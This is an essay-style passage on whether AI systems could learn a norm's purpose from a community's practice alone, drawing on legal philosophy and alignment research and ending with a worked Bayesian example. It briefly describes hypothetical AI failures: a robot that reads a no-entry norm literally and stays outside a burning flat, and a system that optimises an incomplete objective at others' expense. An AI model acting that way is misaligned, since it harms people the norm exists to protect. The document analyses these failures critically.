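# Whether a Norm's Purpose Can Be Learned from a Community's Practice Alone

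## Norms, purposes and values

A social norm is a standard of conduct that members of a community expect of one another and back with approval or disapproval. Common examples are waiting one's turn, keeping promises and lowering one's voice in a library. People can usually say what such a norm is for, and they use that purpose to decide cases nobody had foreseen. Could a newcomer learn the purpose just by studying how the community applies the norm, without first holding views about what is good? Philosophers of law and of social science have long argued over versions of this question. It now matters in the design of artificial intelligence (AI), because some researchers propose that AI systems should follow the norms of the communities they work in, instead of receiving a set of human values from their designers.

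### Norms, preferences and values

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform or avoid an action in a given context, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and enough of them demand that others follow it. In their coffee shop example, many customers put milk in their coffee, but nobody demands that others do, so taking milk is only a widespread preference. Customers do expect one another to get in line, so getting in line is a norm. Someone might defend the line by citing fairness, which is a value, a judgement of what is good or important that bears on many kinds of action in many settings. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) similarly writes that values transcend particular actions and situations, whereas norms usually refer to particular ones.

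Norms can be very narrow. In early research, Malle and colleagues asked people which norms applied in various everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms people named belonged to only one scene. This narrowness is part of what makes norms attractive to engineers, who could prepare a robot to clear tables in a cafeteria without settling what fairness requires everywhere else. But a norm this specific quickly stops providing guidance when the setting changes.

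Norms don't have to be written down. For example, people learn and enforce norms about how close to stand in conversation without a code (Setman and Kelly 2020). Laws are also norms where people expect one another to obey them. Breaking a norm often brings a sanction, which is any response that conveys approval or disapproval. Sanctions that convey disapproval range from a frown to a prison sentence. Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out of their definition of a norm because a community might uphold a norm without ever having needed one. That seems right as a definition, though a newcomer to such a community would have less to learn from.

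The newcomer has to learn from the community's practice, meaning the whole record of how members apply a norm, whom they exempt or excuse, whom they sanction and what reasons they give. The whole record is needed because behaviour alone tells an observer too little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) points out that a purely behavioural account cannot distinguish shared rules of fairness from the collective habit of brushing one's teeth in the morning. It also cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's 1972 report on the Ik, among whom starving hunters went out alone so that nobody could expect a share of the catch. An observer who looked only for acts of sharing would have missed the norm that explained why they hunted alone.

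### Why wording does not settle new cases

The standard example is a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park, which the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined in 1958. The rule plainly excludes an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he observed that situations do not come already labelled as instances of a rule, and that a rule cannot "step forward to claim its own instances".

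Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, objected that even the core depends on something besides words. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, and other citizens who think it an eyesore and invoke the rule against vehicles. The truck is a vehicle in everyday speech, so it should clearly fall within Hart's core, but it is far from obvious that the rule keeps it out.

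Fuller argued that people rely on purpose even in easy cases, without noticing it. They immediately exclude a noisy car from the park because the rule would exclude it whether its purpose was to keep the park quiet or to protect people walking there. On this account, a case is easy when all the plausible purposes lead to the same result. They may lead to different results in a new case, such as a silent electric scooter, which wouldn't disturb the quiet but could injure someone.

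A rule's wording still matters. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, points out that the truck is a puzzle only because the word "vehicle" covers it. If the veterans had asked to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought of the rule. According to a reviewer in Jotwell, a journal of short reviews of legal scholarship, most legal theorists side with Hart about the core, though Schauer's article moved that reviewer to Fuller's side. The disagreement over the core matters less for new cases than it might seem, because many of them fall in the penumbra, where both Hart and Fuller had judges look beyond the wording. Hart, as Schauer reads him, gave judges discretion much like a legislator's in these cases, while Fuller tied them to the rule's purpose, which at least in theory leaves them less room.

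Earlier decisions can mislead a judge who relies on them instead of the rule's purpose. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), a set of course notes, gives an example in which every vehicle in the earlier cases travelled on land, had four wheels and could carry a person. A judge who used those shared features as the test would let helicopters land in the park and turn wheelchairs away. The decisions are part of the practice, but it is very hard to work out which of their features mattered without some idea of what the rule is for.

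### Rules and the justifications behind them

In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) distinguishes a rule from its background justification, the reason for having it. For example, a law might set the minimum driving age at sixteen because only responsible people should drive. Age is only a rough guide to responsibility, so the law stops some careful fifteen-year-olds from driving and lets some reckless adults drive. A rule is over-inclusive where it covers cases that its justification does not, and under-inclusive where it leaves out cases that its justification covers. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule is over-inclusive because it excludes a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive because it does not exclude a bear or a pig.

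Another of Fuller's examples shows both faults. A statute imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest a passenger who was waiting at three in the morning for a delayed train and had nodded off sitting upright. They also arrest a man who had settled down with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who fined the man with the blanket and released the passenger would be unfaithful to the law. Schauer prefers this case to the truck because the passenger was plainly asleep, whereas one can dispute whether a truck on a pedestal is still a vehicle.

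A decision-maker can respond to such a misfit in two ways. She can treat the rule as transparent and correct its result by looking to the justification, or she can treat it as entrenched, Schauer's term for following a rule even where it fails to serve its justification. On his account, a generalisation that nobody entrenches is only a rule of thumb. Correction can narrow the rule, as in letting the guide dog in, or widen it, as in turning the bear away. Schauer notes that widening seems to involve a bolder claim of authority, though he adds that this impression depends on how one compares the harm of wrongly asserting power with the harm of wrongly withholding it. He also allows that a rule may fit its justification perfectly and still fit badly in circumstances that nobody could have imagined when the rulemakers wrote it.

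An official can look past a rule to its justification without weighing everything they care about. An official who asks whether a particular fifteen-year-old is a responsible driver is consulting one justification, and Schauer distinguishes this from asking what would be best all things considered. But justifications have their own justifications. We want responsible drivers because we want fewer people hurt, and we want that for further reasons. An official who considers every one of these reasons ends up weighing everything. The distinction therefore depends largely on whether a decision-maker, human or machine, can stop at the first justification.

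Ordinary people seem to use both wording and purpose when they judge whether a rule has been broken. Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, told 272 volunteers, most of them without legal training, about a restaurant owner who banned dogs to spare customers a nuisance. Each volunteer judged four of eight cases. Nearly everyone said that an unruly dog broke the rule, and only 7% said so of a goldfish. Across the paper's four studies, a rule's text affected judgments more than its purpose did.

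The volunteers rated both a quiet dog and a guide dog as dogs, and as about equally unlikely to bother the other customers (2.6 and 2.5 on a seven-point scale). Yet 90% said that the quiet dog broke the rule, while 48% said that the guide dog did. Neither the wording of the ban nor its stated aim accounts for a gap of that size. The volunteers may have given weight to the needs of a blind customer, which would be a value from outside the rule, or they may have known that restaurants tend to admit guide dogs, which would be a fact about practice. The figures alone do not seem enough to show which explanation is right. The volunteers were young and recruited through social media, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other groups.

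### What "purpose" can mean

In one sense, a norm's purpose is the effect that keeps the norm in existence. Social scientists often have this sense in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises an example from the economist George Akerlof, who explained sharecropping by noting that a tenant with a share of the crop has more reason to work hard than a labourer on a fixed wage, so production rises. The farmers need not see it that way. The entry also warns against seeing a function in every norm, since a norm may serve a goal unrelated to its origin, and many norms survive that are inefficient, unpopular or plainly harmful, such as those that discriminate against women and minorities.

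More often, people mean the professed aim, which is the goal members state when they defend or teach the norm. For a written rule, the counterpart is the rulemaker's goal. In *Three Concepts of Rules*, Moore (1991) understands Schauer's background justifications this way, as facts about somebody's psychology that don't imply the goal was a good one. Most unwritten norms have no rulemaker, so the evidence for the professed aim is what members say to one another.

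A norm's purpose may instead be its best justification, the reason that would best support it, whether or not anyone has ever given that reason. Moore takes this view of rules that a legitimate authority issues. He looks to the value that such a rule can serve, and contrasts his position with that of the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who looks to the intended consequence. Fuller is nearer to Moore. By Schauer's account, Fuller cared about the purpose that a sensible reader would find in a law by assuming the law was sensible, which may be quite different from anything its drafters had in mind. Ronald Dworkin later built a theory of legal interpretation around a related idea.

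A norm's sustaining effect, professed aim and best justification can differ, as the line at a coffee counter shows. The line's sustaining effect may be that it prevents scuffles. Its professed aim is probably fairness, in the sense of first come, first served. A philosopher might say that its best justification is equal respect for each customer's needs, which sometimes means letting a parent with a screaming child go first. If a customer sent machines to hold places in ten lines at once, nobody would scuffle, so the sustaining effect would be intact, but many of the people waiting would call it unfair.

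The three kinds of purpose also differ in how one discovers them. One finds a sustaining effect by investigating causes, and can find a professed aim by listening to what people say. Finding the best justification requires judging which reasons are good, and here the learner's own values seem hardest to keep out.

### What "without separate values" can mean

Separate values are judgements of what is good or important that a learner is given, or acquires, independently of the practice. The claim that a learner could manage without them can also be read in several ways. Suppose a system studies a town's entire record on its park: the wardens' rulings, permits, complaints and fines, and the reasons people gave for them.

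Under reading (a), the claim is only that no designer writes the system a list of values. The system may still form opinions about what parks ought to be like, from the record or from other training.

Under reading (b), which is stricter, the learner makes no value judgements of its own. It can report that the townspeople prize quiet, and use that to predict their rulings, without sharing the value. Moore describes an anthropologist in this position, who recognises that believers treat their religious practices as binding but does not accept those practices as standards for himself or anyone else. Moore takes the contrast from Hart, who called the believer's attitude to a rule "internal" and the observer's "external".

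On reading (c), the learner uses no evaluative content, even in describing what other people think. It could not use a complaint that a skateboarder was rude, because calling someone rude is already an evaluation. Such a learner would come close to what Hart called the extreme external point of view, which takes in regularities of behaviour and ignores the participants' attitudes, so it would have trouble telling a norm from a shared habit such as tooth-brushing.

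The verdict may depend on the reading. If the system inferred from the wardens' rulings that the rule exists to keep the park quiet for people on foot, that would be enough for reading (a). Under reading (b), we would still want to know how the system chose this purpose over its rivals, and whether it relied on its own sense of which purposes are worth having. Under reading (c), it would probably have failed already, since the town counts quiet for people on foot as good.

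Critics of norm-following AI argue that a system cannot apply a norm to a new case unless it knows the norm's purpose, and that this knowledge reintroduces the human values that designers had hoped to do without. Defenders reply that a learner can find the purpose in the community's practice, which includes how it applies the norm, excuses breaches and sanctions conduct. There are two objections to this reply. The same practice may fit many different purposes, and superhuman AI may create situations that have no relevant precedents.

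## The argument that practice already contains the purpose

The defenders of norm-following AI each supply part of the reply that practice already contains the purpose. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Members of a community extend its norms to new cases and mostly agree about the result.
2. They learned to do this from examples, corrections and excuses. Nobody first taught them a theory of what is good.
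3. So a learner can get whatever guides them, including their sense of what a norm is for, from examples, corrections and excuses.
4. So a machine could get it from the same material.

The argument is attractive because almost every adult seems to have learned the purposes of norms this way. But it assumes that examples and corrections were enough to teach them, when people may also have relied on something of their own, such as sympathy or a dislike of being cheated. Even if people bring nothing of their own, a machine could learn the purpose this way only if it drew from the examples and corrections what a child draws from them.

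### Contracts with gaps

In 2019 the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared instructing an AI system to writing a contract. Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't specify what the parties must do in every situation, and they think nearly all contracts are incomplete. Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell restate the comparison, with Trivedi, in a research agenda that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2026. People who instruct an AI system cannot foresee every situation, usually could not work out the best response to each one anyway, and cannot put into words how to choose in all of them. A system that optimises the resulting objective may take resources away from whatever the objective leaves out.

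Contracts between people work despite this because the parties fall back on shared norms. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of a cleaner. Nobody tells a cleaner not to deliberately break the vases, yet everyone expects the cleaner not to. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to fill gaps in the same way. They want a system that can work out how a community would respond, whatever its norms are, rather than one with the norms written in beforehand, which they think is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. Their proposal requires "without separate values" only on reading (a), which says that no designer writes the system a list of values.

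But norms have gaps as well, as the Knight First Amendment Institute agenda admits. It describes an AI agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer. An elected official urges the retailer to drop a supplier who, in different versions of the case, has opposed the official's re-election, has allegedly used unfair labour practices, or has insulted a wealthy local resident. Suppose the retailers' trade association has adopted a norm of resisting political pressure. The agenda suggests that the agent might be able to infer from this alone that it mustn't drop the supplier for opposing the official, but it treats the labour case as less certain. A retailer may have good reason to avoid a firm that mistreats its workers, whoever raises the matter. To decide that case, the agent would want to know what the norm against political pressure is for. So the comparison with contracts explains why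 an AI system needs norms, but the question about purpose arises again for the norms themselves.

### What the newcomer has to predict

Hadfield's account of how communities deal with such gaps comes from a model that she and the political scientist Barry Weingast published in 2012. Hadfield and Weingast ask why people punish and how they come to punish the same things, while most theorists of norms ask why people comply. In their model, a classification institution determines for the whole group which conduct is punishable. The institution may be a court, a council of elders, or just a settled pattern in how people talk around the fire. Members who were not harmed themselves then punish that conduct, for example by mocking the offender or refusing to do business with him, which Hadfield and Weingast call third-party punishment. Because members can predict the punishment, they avoid the conduct,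 and a stable pattern of behaviour results.

The model suits the reply because it produces norms from self-interested individuals without assuming that they share any values. It is less clear why a self-interested bystander would punish anyone. The Knight First Amendment Institute agenda leaves this question open but mentions several possible answers. Punishing might itself be a norm, which people enforce by punishing those who don't punish. It might signal that the punisher still supports the existing order. Or humans might have an innate taste for punishing wrongdoers, in which case a human newcomer already has something that a machine may lack.

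Where the classification institution is only a pattern of talk and behaviour, a newcomer has to learn what is punishable by watching what people avoid and punish, and perhaps by asking them. In *Alignment is social*, a talk to AI researchers, Hadfield (2025) claims that anyone dropped into any human community, at any place and time, could figure out its norms from observed behaviour. She calls this general ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to the right conduct and adjust one's own conduct normative competence, and she wants to build it into machines instead of a stored list of norms. Her claim about people is plausible within limits, but a visitor can learn to avoid giving offence in a village long before she can tell what the villagers would say about something none of them has seen.

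The agenda also states the newcomer's task mathematically. A classification scheme C labels every action in every situation as permissible or impermissible. A sanctioning scheme σ describes how each agent responds to violations, and π* is a set of policies, one for each agent, such that no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. The newcomer does not know θ = (C, σ, π*). It starts with a probability for each candidate θ, revises these probabilities as it sees how others respond, and chooses actions by their expected payoff, including expected sanctions. The newcomer is competent to within ε if, across the communities it might find itself in, it falls short of an agent that knew θ from the start by at most ε. The agenda notes that ε cannot be made arbitrarily small if the only way to discover a rule is to break it and be punished. It conjectures, but does not show, that human norm systems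 have enough structure in common for a newcomer to do well.

Nothing in θ represents a purpose. A learner who knew C for every action in every situation would not need one, but no community's record covers every situation, so the learner has to infer the rest of C from the part it has seen. It could do this by knowing that the park rule exists to protect quiet, or by comparing new cases with past ones. The mathematics does not favour either method. The learner's beliefs about an unseen case will depend partly on the probabilities it started with.

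For hard cases, the paper proposes new institutions, such as citizen assemblies and digital juries, that would maintain a written standard, produce example rulings and answer an agent's questions while it works. Some questions would go to a human jury, and others to a system that predicts what such a jury would say. The system's operators would regularly check its predictions against real verdicts. This seems sensible, but it changes the reply, because the agent no longer has to understand what a norm is for if it can ask people who do. Such an agent could satisfy reading (b), under which the learner makes no value judgements of its own, since it only has to predict a verdict, though the jurors would still have to make value judgements.

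The proposal also casts doubt on how far members agree about new cases before anyone has ruled on them. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute agenda, disputes about classification multiply as societies grow more varied, and people begin to want an authority that can settle them. Hadfield calls this a demand for law. To coordinate punishment, the authority has to issue general rules, which leave gaps of their own. So in a large society much of the agreement may come after the ruling. People can disagree even about familiar cases. The volunteers whom Struchiner and colleagues asked about a restaurant's ban on dogs split almost evenly over the guide dog.

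### Where members' judgements come from

Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and his co-authors give the most detailed support for the claim that people learn norms without a theory of value. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2024) and *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2026), they model human conduct as pattern completion. A large language model continues a text in a way its training makes likely. On their account, a person similarly continues a situation, in effect by asking what someone like her does in a situation like this one.

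They illustrate this with a woman called Alice, who sees an apple and a banana on a table. She is hungry and remembers liking apples, so the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would have a stronger effect and would come back to her in many more situations. The model never calculates how much Alice values anything. She may develop tastes and values, but she gets them from experience, much of which consists of other people's norms.

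Leibo and colleagues (2026) define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. On their test, a person is sensitive to convention if replacing some of her memories of one action, such as driving on the left, with memories of another, such as driving on the right, makes her more likely to do the other, and if this effect grows as more memories are replaced. They count any expression of approval or disapproval as a sanction. They call behaviour normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative, provided that the convention holds among strangers and not just within a family or a circle of friends.

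Under these definitions, sanctioning is itself something people learn from precedent. The definitions also explain how bystanders learn. If you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, your friend learns something about how people expect a prime minister to behave, even though the prime minister never hears of it. Children pick up norms so early that by the age of two or three they react negatively to people who violate them, according to research that Leibo and colleagues cite.

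The theory also bears on whether members agree. People who share a culture generally agree about how close to stand in conversation, although they cannot state the rule they follow. Leibo and colleagues call such norms implicit, as opposed to explicit norms such as laws and proverbs. In the later paper they assume that adults of the same culture would complete a pattern in nearly the same way, but only in customary situations. They also say that people struggle in unfamiliar environments and when norms conflict. The reply depends on people agreeing about cases that are not customary, which the theory doesn't establish.

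A bigger problem for the reply is that, on this theory, a purpose need not guide people at all. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment by Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla (2007) in which people kept busy with another task stopped rationalising their moral judgements but still made them. They conclude that people often judge first and find reasons afterwards. If so, the reasons in a community's record may be poor evidence of what moved the people who applied the norm, although those reasons are the main evidence of its professed aim.

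Leibo and colleagues do think norms can serve a function. They suggest, for example, that some religious dietary rules may have persisted because they happened to protect people from disease, long before anyone understood why. But this protection is a purpose only in the sense that it helps keep the norm in place. Believers who knew nothing about disease could not have used it to decide whether a new food was forbidden. Presumably they compared the new food with the old ones. The theory thus explains how people might extend a norm consistently without knowing what it is for. That explanation is useful for building norm-following machines, but it differs from the claim that the practice contains the purpose.

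Even if values are a product of norms, people might still use them to extend norms to new cases. Leibo and colleagues reject the idea that a society rests on a hidden value that all its members share, and they think norms and institutions hold societies together by managing disagreement. Suppose they are right and every value Alice holds came from her community's norms. She might have learned to care about fairness from years of taking turns and sharing toys, and she might use that concern to judge a machine that holds places in ten lines at once. Someone who had seen only people standing in line would lack that concern.

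The same difficulty affects their best evidence about machines. In 2016 a group of AI safety researchers described a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but set aside stray phones, because somebody probably wants the phone back. They expected such common-sense constraints to be hard to specify in the robot's objective. Leibo and colleagues reply that a language model has already learned that phones are more likely to belong to someone, and that one can simply tell it to behave as a human janitor would. This supports the step from people to machines, at least for familiar cases. But the model learned about phones from a vast amount of human writing, including a good deal of moral opinion from many communities. Its success therefore fits reading (a), but doesn't show that one community's practice would have been enough.

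A learner of this kind would also take on a community's faults. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that "appropriate" does not mean "morally good", and point out that slaveholding societies considered slavery appropriate.

### Whether norms are easier to learn than values

In 2019, Shah argued for learning norms rather than values. He divided value learning into learning what to do and learning what not to do, and argued that ordinary AI research will make progress on the first, while catastrophe comes from failures at the second. Norms mostly concern what not to do. Values are hard to define, and people do not fully know their own, but they seem to learn their society's norms fairly well. Researchers can also test a system against many familiar norms. Shah treats humans as proof that the problem can be solved, a direct inference from people to machines.

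He thinks following norms is easier than learning human values well enough to let a machine optimise the world for them, but he doesn't claim it is easier than every other approach to safety. With norm-following systems, people would still decide where society is heading and use AI as a tool, so the systems would only need to understand enough to avoid disaster. He also concedes that norm following is not obviously an optimisation problem, which may make it hard to combine with current methods of building AI.

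One of his examples suggests that norms and values are harder to separate than the proposal implies. A visitor who sees a clean carpet can infer that she should not walk across it in muddy shoes, and an unbroken vase suggests a norm against knocking it over. Shah and his colleagues had shown that a machine can draw such conclusions with a variant of inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for working out what people want from what they do. The carpet is clean because somebody took the trouble to keep it clean, so the machine learns the norm by inferring something the owner cares about. Reading (b) allows this, since the machine can attribute the wish for a clean carpet to the owner without sharing it, but reading (c) forbids evaluative content even in descriptions of other people. The example also supports part of the critics' case, because the machine has to learn at least one small,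 local value to learn the norm.

A reader of Shah's proposal asked about a robot outside a burning flat with someone trapped inside. The robot has learned the norm against entering a home without an invitation, so it doesn't go in. Shah agreed that written norms, read literally, have many such edge cases, and said that a system would have to infer the real norm from what people do and say. In this case it probably could, because people break down doors to rescue others and their neighbours praise them for it.

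### Three levels of compliance

In a 2022 talk, Tan Zhi-Xuan, an AI researcher then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described three kinds of compliance that fit the robot's options. Under mere compliance, a system does what the norm explicitly requires, so the robot stays outside. Under wilful compliance, the robot also infers the terms that everyone takes for granted, such as an exception for rescue, so it goes in. Enlightened compliance means acting on the principles behind the norm, which may involve revising the norm. The robot might point out that people worry about uninvited guests partly because guests see and remember things, and that a machine with cameras calls for a stricter rule when there is no fire.

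Zhi-Xuan partly supports the reply, because she wants systems to learn norms from human behaviour and from people's judgements about it. She argues, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had, that many of our preferences result from thinking about how other people would respond, so preferences are a poor place to start. But she also objects that a system which only infers existing norms will pick up bad ones, and that it cannot adapt even the good ones to new situations unless it understands the functions they serve. To understand these functions, it would have to reconstruct the social evolution and deliberation that produced the norms.

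In her view, this takes a kind of reasoning as well as a record. She draws on contractualism, the family of moral theories that look for principles people could justify to one another. She also cites experiments by Sydney Levine and colleagues, who found that ordinary people's moral judgements fit a model in which they ask what would happen if everyone did the same thing. This finding complicates the claim that people learn to extend norms from examples and corrections, because they can ask that question about cases for which they have no examples. They may well have learned to ask it from their parents, but then they learned something more general than the practice surrounding any one norm.

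Zhi-Xuan's ultimate target is what a society would agree to after rational deliberation in which people justify their positions to one another. She hopes that designers can give a system this framework without deciding what the deliberation should conclude. But she wants the deliberation to take place under conditions such as freedom of expression and equality among the participants, and equality is itself a value. Her proposal satisfies even reading (a) only if values built into a procedure don't count. One commenter on the talk doubted that a procedure would be enough anyway. He argued that a majority might agree to exploit a minority unless the designers had marked some things as obviously wrong beforehand. Zhi-Xuan later joined Tenenbaum, Goodman and colleagues in writing *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, which proposes that AI systems use a set of mental shortcuts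 to approximate the agreements that rational parties would reach. A community's actual practice can be evidence about such an agreement, but observing the practice is no longer enough to establish what the agreement would be.

Another commenter made the sharpest criticism. He agreed with everything she said about enlightened compliance and thought anything less would be awful, because a machine that read norms literally would behave like a bad lawyer. In his view, though, the benefit comes entirely from whatever distinguishes enlightened compliance from the other kinds. Learning that involves "basically the same computations", and much the same research problems and political pitfalls, whether one calls it learning the spirit of the law or learning human values.

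Zhi-Xuan accepted that literal readings are not enough. She replied that a system should keep several interpretations of a norm in mind and allow for unstated terms. But she thought wilful compliance would go further than he supposed. Almost every use of AI comes with role-specific limits on seeking power, and a system could learn these as implied terms. It would then not have to learn everyone's preferences, which she considers far harder to compute and harder to agree on politically.

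Her answer is a good one for wilful compliance. A system that works out why a library requires quiet is learning something that people value, perhaps by the same method it would use to learn any other value, but it doesn't need to find out what each reader wants from life. That difference in scale matters a great deal to an engineer. Her answer is weaker for enlightened compliance, where a system has to judge whether the norm is worth keeping, and there the commenter's charge seems right. He also doubted that narrow roles would be enough, since people in them often cause harm that they could have avoided only by taking a much broader view of their responsibilities. If he is right, a system can't always stop at the first justification for a norm, and the further it goes, the more of a community's values it will have to learn.

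## What applying, excusing and sanctioning reveal about a norm

Suppose a sign in a library's reading room forbids phone calls, and nobody has written down why. A newcomer can think of three purposes. The ban might keep the room quiet, spare readers the visual distraction of people gesturing and pacing, or protect privacy, because callers reveal other people's affairs and phones can take pictures. She watches the staff for an afternoon. They rebuke a man talking on his phone, but they ignore a woman texting silently and a student silently photographing another reader.

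### What staff rebuke and what they ignore

The newcomer can weigh this evidence with Bayes' rule, a method for revising probabilities after observations. She gives each possible purpose a prior, which is how plausible she finds it before she observes the staff. Then, for each purpose, she estimates how likely the staff would be to act as they did if that were the norm's purpose. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

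| | Quiet | Freedom from visual distraction | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Likelihood that staff rebuke a caller | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood that staff ignore silent texting | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Likelihood that staff ignore a silent photograph of another reader | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Product of the three likelihoods | 0.729 | 0.168 | 0.035 |
| Probability after the afternoon | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

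She multiplies each prior by the three likelihoods and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. The equal priors cancel out, so the probability that the purpose is quiet is 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.168 + 0.035), or about 0.78. Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that, whatever the purpose is, the staff's response to one reader does not affect their response to the next.

The rebuke contributed little to this result. Alone, it would have raised the probability of quiet from 0.33 to 0.41, whereas the two acts that staff ignored would alone have raised it to 0.74. The sign forbids calls, so staff would probably rebuke a caller whatever the ban was for. Similarly, any plausible purpose would justify keeping Fuller's noisy car out of the park. Staff's responses to texting and photography are more informative because they depend more on the ban's purpose. Staff who cared about visual distraction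 might well object to a glowing screen, and staff who cared about privacy would almost certainly stop someone from photographing a stranger.

Hadfield defines normative competence partly as the ability to detect sanctions. A system would also have to notice when a sanction it might have expected did not come, because that is the best evidence in the reading room.

That is harder than noticing a rebuke, because the staff may not have seen the photograph. Suppose the newcomer thinks the staff miss half of all silent photographs. The likelihood of no rebuke if the ban protects privacy then rises from 0.1 to 0.55. Her probability that the ban protects privacy ends at about 0.17 instead of 0.04, and her probability that it protects quiet falls to 0.66.

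People also ignore conduct they know breaks a rule. *Children passively allow other's rule violations in cooperative situations* describes experiments in which seven-year-olds rarely broke the rules of a game themselves but did not tell on adult partners who broke them. The children seem to have valued cooperation above enforcement. An observer who took their silence for permission would have misunderstood the rules.

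The newcomer's likelihoods depend on knowledge she did not get from watching the staff. To assign the 0.1, she had to know that people who value privacy dislike being photographed by strangers. Reading (b) allows this, since she can know what people mind without minding it herself. But she probably learned it from a lifetime among other people, and she would not have learned it from the reading room's own record. She also could not distinguish between two purposes that predict the same response to everything she has seen.

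### Exemptions and excuses

Staff sometimes ask for an explanation before deciding what to do, and the explanations they accept are evidence too. In *A Plea for Excuses*, the philosopher J. L. Austin (1956) imagines someone who has dropped a tea-tray. He might say that an emotional storm was about to break out, which is a justification because he accepts responsibility for dropping the tray but denies that it was bad to do so. Saying that there was a wasp is instead an excuse, because he admits that dropping the tray was bad but does not accept full responsibility, or perhaps any.

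When a community accepts a justification, it rules that the conduct did not break the norm or was rightly done. This exemption marks the norm's boundary, because other people may do the same in similar circumstances. Accepting an excuse changes only the blame and leaves the boundary where it was. For example, if a community excuses someone for dropping a tray because of a wasp, the norm against dropping trays still applies in similar circumstances.

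Hart had made a related point in 1949, when he called legal concepts such as contract "defeasible". An agreement that meets the usual conditions is a contract unless a defence such as fraud or duress defeats it, and Hart thought nobody could explain the concept without that "unless". Social norms seem to work much the same way. An accusation of breaking one stands unless the accused has a good answer, so a learner who has seen only typical breaches does not yet know the norm. The learner also has to learn which answers succeed, and whether each shows that the conduct was acceptable or only that the person was not to blame.

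Suppose the newcomer now hears a reader's phone ring loudly. The reader explains that his daughter must have turned the ringer on, and the staff let him off. If the newcomer takes this for an exemption, she will think that the room permits loud ringing. Such permission would be very unlikely if the ban were meant to keep the room quiet (say 0.05), but fairly likely if it were meant to prevent visual distraction (0.6) or protect privacy (0.9). Her probability for quiet would fall from 0.78 to 0.22, and visual distraction would become her leading hypothesis at 0.60. If she instead recognises an excuse, she should hardly change her mind, because staff would forgive an honest accident whatever the ban was for.

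The opposite mistake, taking an exception for an excuse, can be more dangerous. The robot at the burning flat, for example, should learn from neighbours' praise for a rescuer that the norm against entering uninvited does not apply to rescues. If it took the praise for an excuse, it would conclude that the neighbours had overlooked a wrong, and it would stay outside the next burning flat.

A record that lists only who escaped punishment would not show which kind of answer the community had accepted, so the learner would need to know what happened afterwards. The man with the ringing phone apologises and staff tell him to check it next time, while the rescuer does not apologise and nobody asks her to be more careful. These signs are useful but not conclusive, since polite people apologise for things that were not wrong. Baron notes in *Excuses, Excuses* that even philosophers have found it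 difficult to agree on what separates the two defences. She also points out that some defences do not clear the accused. For example, a diplomat with immunity may escape punishment without anyone thinking the act was right or that somebody else was to blame, so a learner should draw no conclusion about the norm from that case.

An exemption can still mislead a learner about purpose. If the staff allow a deaf reader to make a video call in sign language, the exemption is strong evidence that the ban is for quiet, because the call is silent. It also counts against visual distraction as the purpose. But the staff might also allow a doctor to talk someone through a resuscitation over the phone. Her call is as loud as anyone else's, and they allow it because a life matters more than quiet. This exemption shows how they rank the ban's purpose against something else. A learner who assumed that exempted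 acts never harm the norm's purpose would wrongly conclude from the doctor's call that the ban had nothing to do with noise.

The doctor's case gives some support to both sides. Defenders can say that the ranking of life above quiet is observable in the practice, while critics can say that the system has had to learn how much the community values life just to learn one small norm about phones. The case poses little difficulty for reading (a), which requires only that no designer write the system a list of values. But the case makes it seem less likely that a system could learn norms one at a time, without knowing much about what people value.

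Refusals are harder still to interpret. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* presents a formal model in which people must decide how far to tolerate a partner who fails to cooperate and claims hardship. The model predicts that rules will be more rigid where such claims are hard to check. For example, women in late pregnancy often get seats on public transport, while women in early pregnancy, whose needs are comparable but less visible, get them much less often. An observer might wrongly infer that the norm exists only to help women who are visibly pregnant. The model also predicts that people will apply rules more rigidly to anyone they consider impulsive or untrustworthy. So when a community rejects a plea, the learner has to work out whether the plea was irrelevant to the norm, nobody could verify it, or people did not trust the person making it.

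### What a fine means

A sanction shows that somebody has responded to conduct, but the same response can mean different things. A well-known example comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to stay after closing time. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998) tested whether a fine would reduce the problem. Six private centres introduced the fine and four others served as a control group, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's summary of the study.

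For four weeks the researchers only counted late parents. For the next twelve weeks the six centres charged ten shekels per child when a parent arrived more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents increased significantly and did not go back down after the centres removed the fine.

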